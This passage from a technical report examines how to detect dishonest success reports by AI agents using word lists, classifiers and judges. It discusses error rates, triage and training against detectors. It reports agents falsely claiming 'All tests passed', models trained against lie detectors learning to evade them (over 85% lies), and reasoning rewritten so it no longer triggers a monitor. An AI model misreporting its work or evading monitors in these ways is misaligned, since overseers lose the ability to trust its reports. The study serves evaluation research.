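The record may show that an agent's claim is false without showing that the agent knew it was false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" when the test log contradicts it. The report is wrong, but the verdict on honesty remains inconclusive without evidence of what the agent believed, such as a note in its reasoning that one test had failed.

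Having the record also does not guarantee that a judge will use it properly. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could use tools to gather their own evidence. A single false note attributed to an authority reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even when the judge had collected decisive evidence. A flag from a word list could have a similar effect, so withholding the flag from the judge is safer.

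The measured rate of dishonesty can depend on the choice of judge. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used several judges to grade the same runs. The main comparisons between conditions came out the same way, but some judges gave substantially different rates. One judge occasionally produced output that the scoring program could not read, and the program counted it as "no lie". Anyone using a judge should count unreadable verdicts separately.

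### The instruments side by side

The figures below come from different tasks and use different definitions of dishonesty, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Instrument | What it reads | Measured performance | Error on honest statements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The final message | Advani's patterns caught about 89% of false successes in failed runs | About 7% of honest failures; 40% of messages that were not overclaims for a list of completion claims in Dhuri's coding study | Almost no computing, but time to write and validate the list |
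| Word-frequency classifier | The closing message | Advani: AUROC 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks, 0.67 to 0.70 in a new domain | About 5% of true successes when it flags 10% of conversations; unknown for honest failures | About a millisecond per conversation, plus labelled examples from each domain |
| Call-sequence classifier | The agent's calls to apps | Advani: AUROC 0.95 on new tasks, among failed runs only | No published rate | Little computing, plus labelled runs |
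| Prompted model reading prose | A statement or transcript | Miah and colleagues: 56% to 80% accuracy for GPT-4o on human statements | LLaMA 3.1 wrongly accused 11 of the 16 speakers it found vague in one dataset | One model call per statement |
| Judge asked whether the task is complete | The conversation, usually with tool output | Advani: AUROC of 0.64 at best | About 8% of true successes when it flags 10% of conversations | About four seconds per conversation |
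| Judge asked to check claims | The report and the agent's record | Yang and colleagues: macro-F1 of 93% | About 5% of faithful reports, if its errors were evenly split | A strong model, complete logs and much more text to process |

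## Using the score in monitoring and training

The same error rates can be acceptable in one use of a lexical score and harmful in another.

| Use | Effect of a false positive | Effect of a missed dishonest report | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing reports for a person to read | Wastes a few minutes | Nobody reads the report | Flagged reports that are dishonest more often than the rest |
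| Reporting a model's rate of dishonesty | Raises the flagged share | Lowers the flagged share | Current error rates for that model |
| Rewarding or penalising a model in training | Discourages an honest report | Encourages a dishonest one | Few errors, even after the model's wording changes |

An evaluator who reports a rate can correct for even frequent errors if their frequency is known. This correction isn't possible in training, because each error influences how the model later writes.

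### How many honest reports a reviewer opens

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are dishonest, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 35 dishonest reports and 95 honest ones, so a reviewer who opens every flagged report reads 95 / 35, or about 2.7, honest reports for each dishonest one. In general, the number is

(1 − b)·f / (b·s),

where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate.

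| Base rate | Honest reports opened per dishonest one, random order | Honest reports opened per dishonest one, flagged reports only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 14 |
| 5% | 19 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6 |

At every base rate, this classifier cuts by a factor of s / f, which is seven, the number of honest reports a reviewer must read to find one dishonest report. Whether 14 honest reports for each dishonest one is too many depends on how long each report takes to check and how much harm a missed dishonest report could do.

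Operators can set the threshold by looking at how many false successes each extra batch of reading finds. Advani, who proposes his detector for this kind of triage, gives its precision at three flag rates. In 1,000 of his conversations, about 70 would be false successes. The 50 highest-scoring conversations would contain about 36 of them, the next 50 another 14, and the next 100 only 12. In that last batch, a reviewer would open about seven genuine successes for each false one. The remaining 800 conversations would contain about eight false successes, or one per 99 genuine ones, so most operators would stop before reading them.

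Reviewers should still spend part of their time on randomly chosen unflagged reports. Otherwise they will never find the 15 dishonest reports that the classifier missed in the first example, and they won't notice if that number starts to grow.

### Training against a word list

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the rule subtracts a point for every flagged report. After a run in which four tests failed, a coding agent might produce any of these invented reports:

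| Report | True? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass and the feature is fully verified." | No | Yes |
| "The suite is green and the feature is ready." | No | No |
| "Four tests fail, so the feature isn't finished." | Yes | No |

The penalty makes the first report less likely, but it treats the second and third alike. If another part of the reward favours good news, for example because human raters prefer it, training will push the model towards the second report. The flagged share will then fall while the claims remain as false as before. The penalty also discourages "All tests pass" after a successful run, so honest reports may become vaguer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards based on automatically checked answers, rather than human ratings, train models to make claims they can't support.

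### Experiments with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025) provide the closest detailed evidence in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

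The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. This scoring imitates a cheap reviewer who likes a convincing lie, backed by a careful reviewer who reads only what the detector flags. The chance that the simulated reviewer prefers the lie is

e^(points for the lie) / (e^(points for the lie) + e^(points for the truth)),

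which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper gives 5% for the detected lie, but its formula yields 12%, the figure in a later study.)

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, the model generates its own answers and a second model, trained on the preferences, scores them. With DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. Another language model classified the resulting answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained models.

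| Training method | Detector's sensitivity | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Lies rose to over 85% of answers with GRPO once the detector's sensitivity fell below about 75%, but stayed under 25% with DPO at realistic sensitivities. In Cundy and Gleave's explanation, a model trained with GRPO writes its own answers and gets direct feedback on which lies escape detection, while a model trained with DPO learns from fixed pairs and has little chance to find out.

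Honesty also depended on how strongly the training penalised departures from an earlier version of the model. When the detector's sensitivity was about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, every answer began with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". A word list that counts hedges as a sign of honesty would have scored these answers as more honest because of that opening.

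The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), tested models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector sensitivity of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. But a detector set to such high sensitivity can wrongly flag many truthful answers. At 90% sensitivity, a detector trained and used on the same kind of data wrongly flagged under 3% of truthful answers, except in the smallest models. When the researchers trained it on the MASK benchmark instead, it wrongly flagged more than 30% for the Qwen models.

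One variant rejects every flagged answer without a careful review, so it resembles an automatic penalty. It produced about as little deception as the original method, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful answers. The study did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities, so this result doesn't show that such false positives are harmless.

Training also affected wording. Nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these answers were truthful, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. After such training, "I must disclose" would barely help distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

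### From lie detectors to word lists

The detectors in both studies use the model's internal activations, not its words, so applying the results to word lists is an inference. Word lists would probably do worse. Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%, and even Advani's patterns, which did well on failed runs, caught only about 89% of the false successes in those runs. A word list's sensitivity would also fall during training as the model replaced the listed phrases. However, both studies deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, and training that gives false claims no such advantage might produce less evasion.

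An earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Cundy and Gleave discuss, is closer to word lists in that its monitor read text. Training penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

No one appears to have trained a language model against a word list for dishonesty and then checked whether its claims became more accurate. But a model can learn to avoid listed phrases while largely keeping its abilities. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid the clichés of machine-written fiction. Wherever a listed phrase was about to begin, the training favoured other continuations, such as naming a princess Nadia instead of the overused Elara. With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, the phrases became 83% to 92% less frequent in one model, while its scores in mathematics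 and general knowledge stayed within 1% to 3% of the original. Similar training could presumably make an agent write "finished" instead of "successfully completed" without making it finish more of its work.

Rewarding certain words can be as misleading as penalising them. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording and rewarded it according to how well its emotion words matched a reference list. The model began to produce long strings of emotion words because each extra word raised the chance of a match, so the researchers had to add a penalty for length. Training a model on a score that rewards hedges could similarly lead it to fill its reports with "may" and "possibly".

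Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, measures something closer to honesty, but the evidence is weak. The training mainly rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers and added up to half a point for words expressing certainty. Calibration became slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the change (p = 0.38), and the design can't separate the effects of the two rewards.

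A reward can also come to depend on word counts by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, to prefer polite answers that happened to contain 37% more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Anyone training a reward model for honesty should therefore check whether the preferred examples contain more hedges or fewer completion phrases than the rejected ones.

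A safer approach is to base the reward on how well the agent's report matches its record, and to keep the word list out of training. Using the lexical score to choose which version of a model to release creates a weaker form of the same problem, since it favours versions that happen to avoid the listed phrases.

### When a list goes stale

A model's wording can change even if nobody trains it against the list. Advani trained detectors on customer-service conversations by two models from 2024 and tested them on conversations by the newer models in his main study. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.73, compared with about 0.9 when he left one of the newer models out of training and tested on it. Some of the drop may come from changes in the benchmark, since the older models' conversations used an earlier version.

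Instructions can change vocabulary too. Some users complain that Claude keeps describing its answers as "honest", which they find uninformative or even suspicious. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the standing instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated February 2026, include a rule against using "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, from April, don't include this rule. It appears again in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, with the explanation that such words come across as disingenuous. A word list containing "honestly" could therefore produce different scores for these models for reasons unrelated to honesty. The instructions apply to Anthropic's own apps but not to software that uses the models through its API, so the list may need separate validation in each setting, even for the same model.

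Several signs suggest that a list has gone stale:

- The flagged share changes sharply after an update to the model or its instructions, while the share of failed tasks stays the same.
- The listed phrases become rare, but the logs contradict as many reports as before.
- Reviewers find more false alarms among flagged reports, or more dishonest reports among unflagged ones.
- The corrected rate of dishonesty falls below zero.

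A reasonable rule is to validate again whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its tasks change, and after any training or selection that used the score. A monthly check can catch slower changes in between. For example, if the validated false positive rate is 5%, a reviewer could collect 200 reports that the records show to be honest and start a new validation if the list flags 17 or more. The list would flag that many about 2% of the time if the rate were still 5%, and about 80% of the time if it had doubled to 10%.

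Sensitivity is harder to monitor because a random sample may contain few dishonest reports. One option is to keep a set of tasks that have produced overclaims and give them to each new model version. Rescoring the old reports would be pointless, since a frozen list always labels them the same way.

### What to publish with a score

Anyone who publishes a lexical honesty score should disclose:

- the full list, including its matching rules, threshold and version;
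- the population it was applied to, meaning the models, instructions, tasks and dates;
- the source of the ground truth, and how the labellers treated ambiguous reports;
- the sensitivity and false positive rate for each model, with intervals;
- the flagged share and the corrected rate, also with an interval;
- any use of the score to train or select the models.

If the reports come from an artificial test, Bronder's checks on the test's design belong there too. Publishing the list lets others find errors in it, but also lets developers train their models to avoid the phrases. Evaluators can reduce this risk by withholding the list until they have collected the reports and by revalidating it before scoring later models.

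The table below adds intervals to the earlier invented example, in which two equally dishonest models phrase honest reports differently. For each model, the evaluators scored 1,000 reports and validated the list on 100 dishonest and 200 honest ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (71% to 87%) | 80% (71% to 87%) |
| False positive rate | 5% (3% to 9%) | 25% (20% to 31%) |
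| Corrected rate of dishonesty | 10% (5% to 15%) | 10% (−1% to 21%) |

The intervals are too wide for the list to establish a difference between the models, or to rule out a rate of either zero or 20% for Model B.
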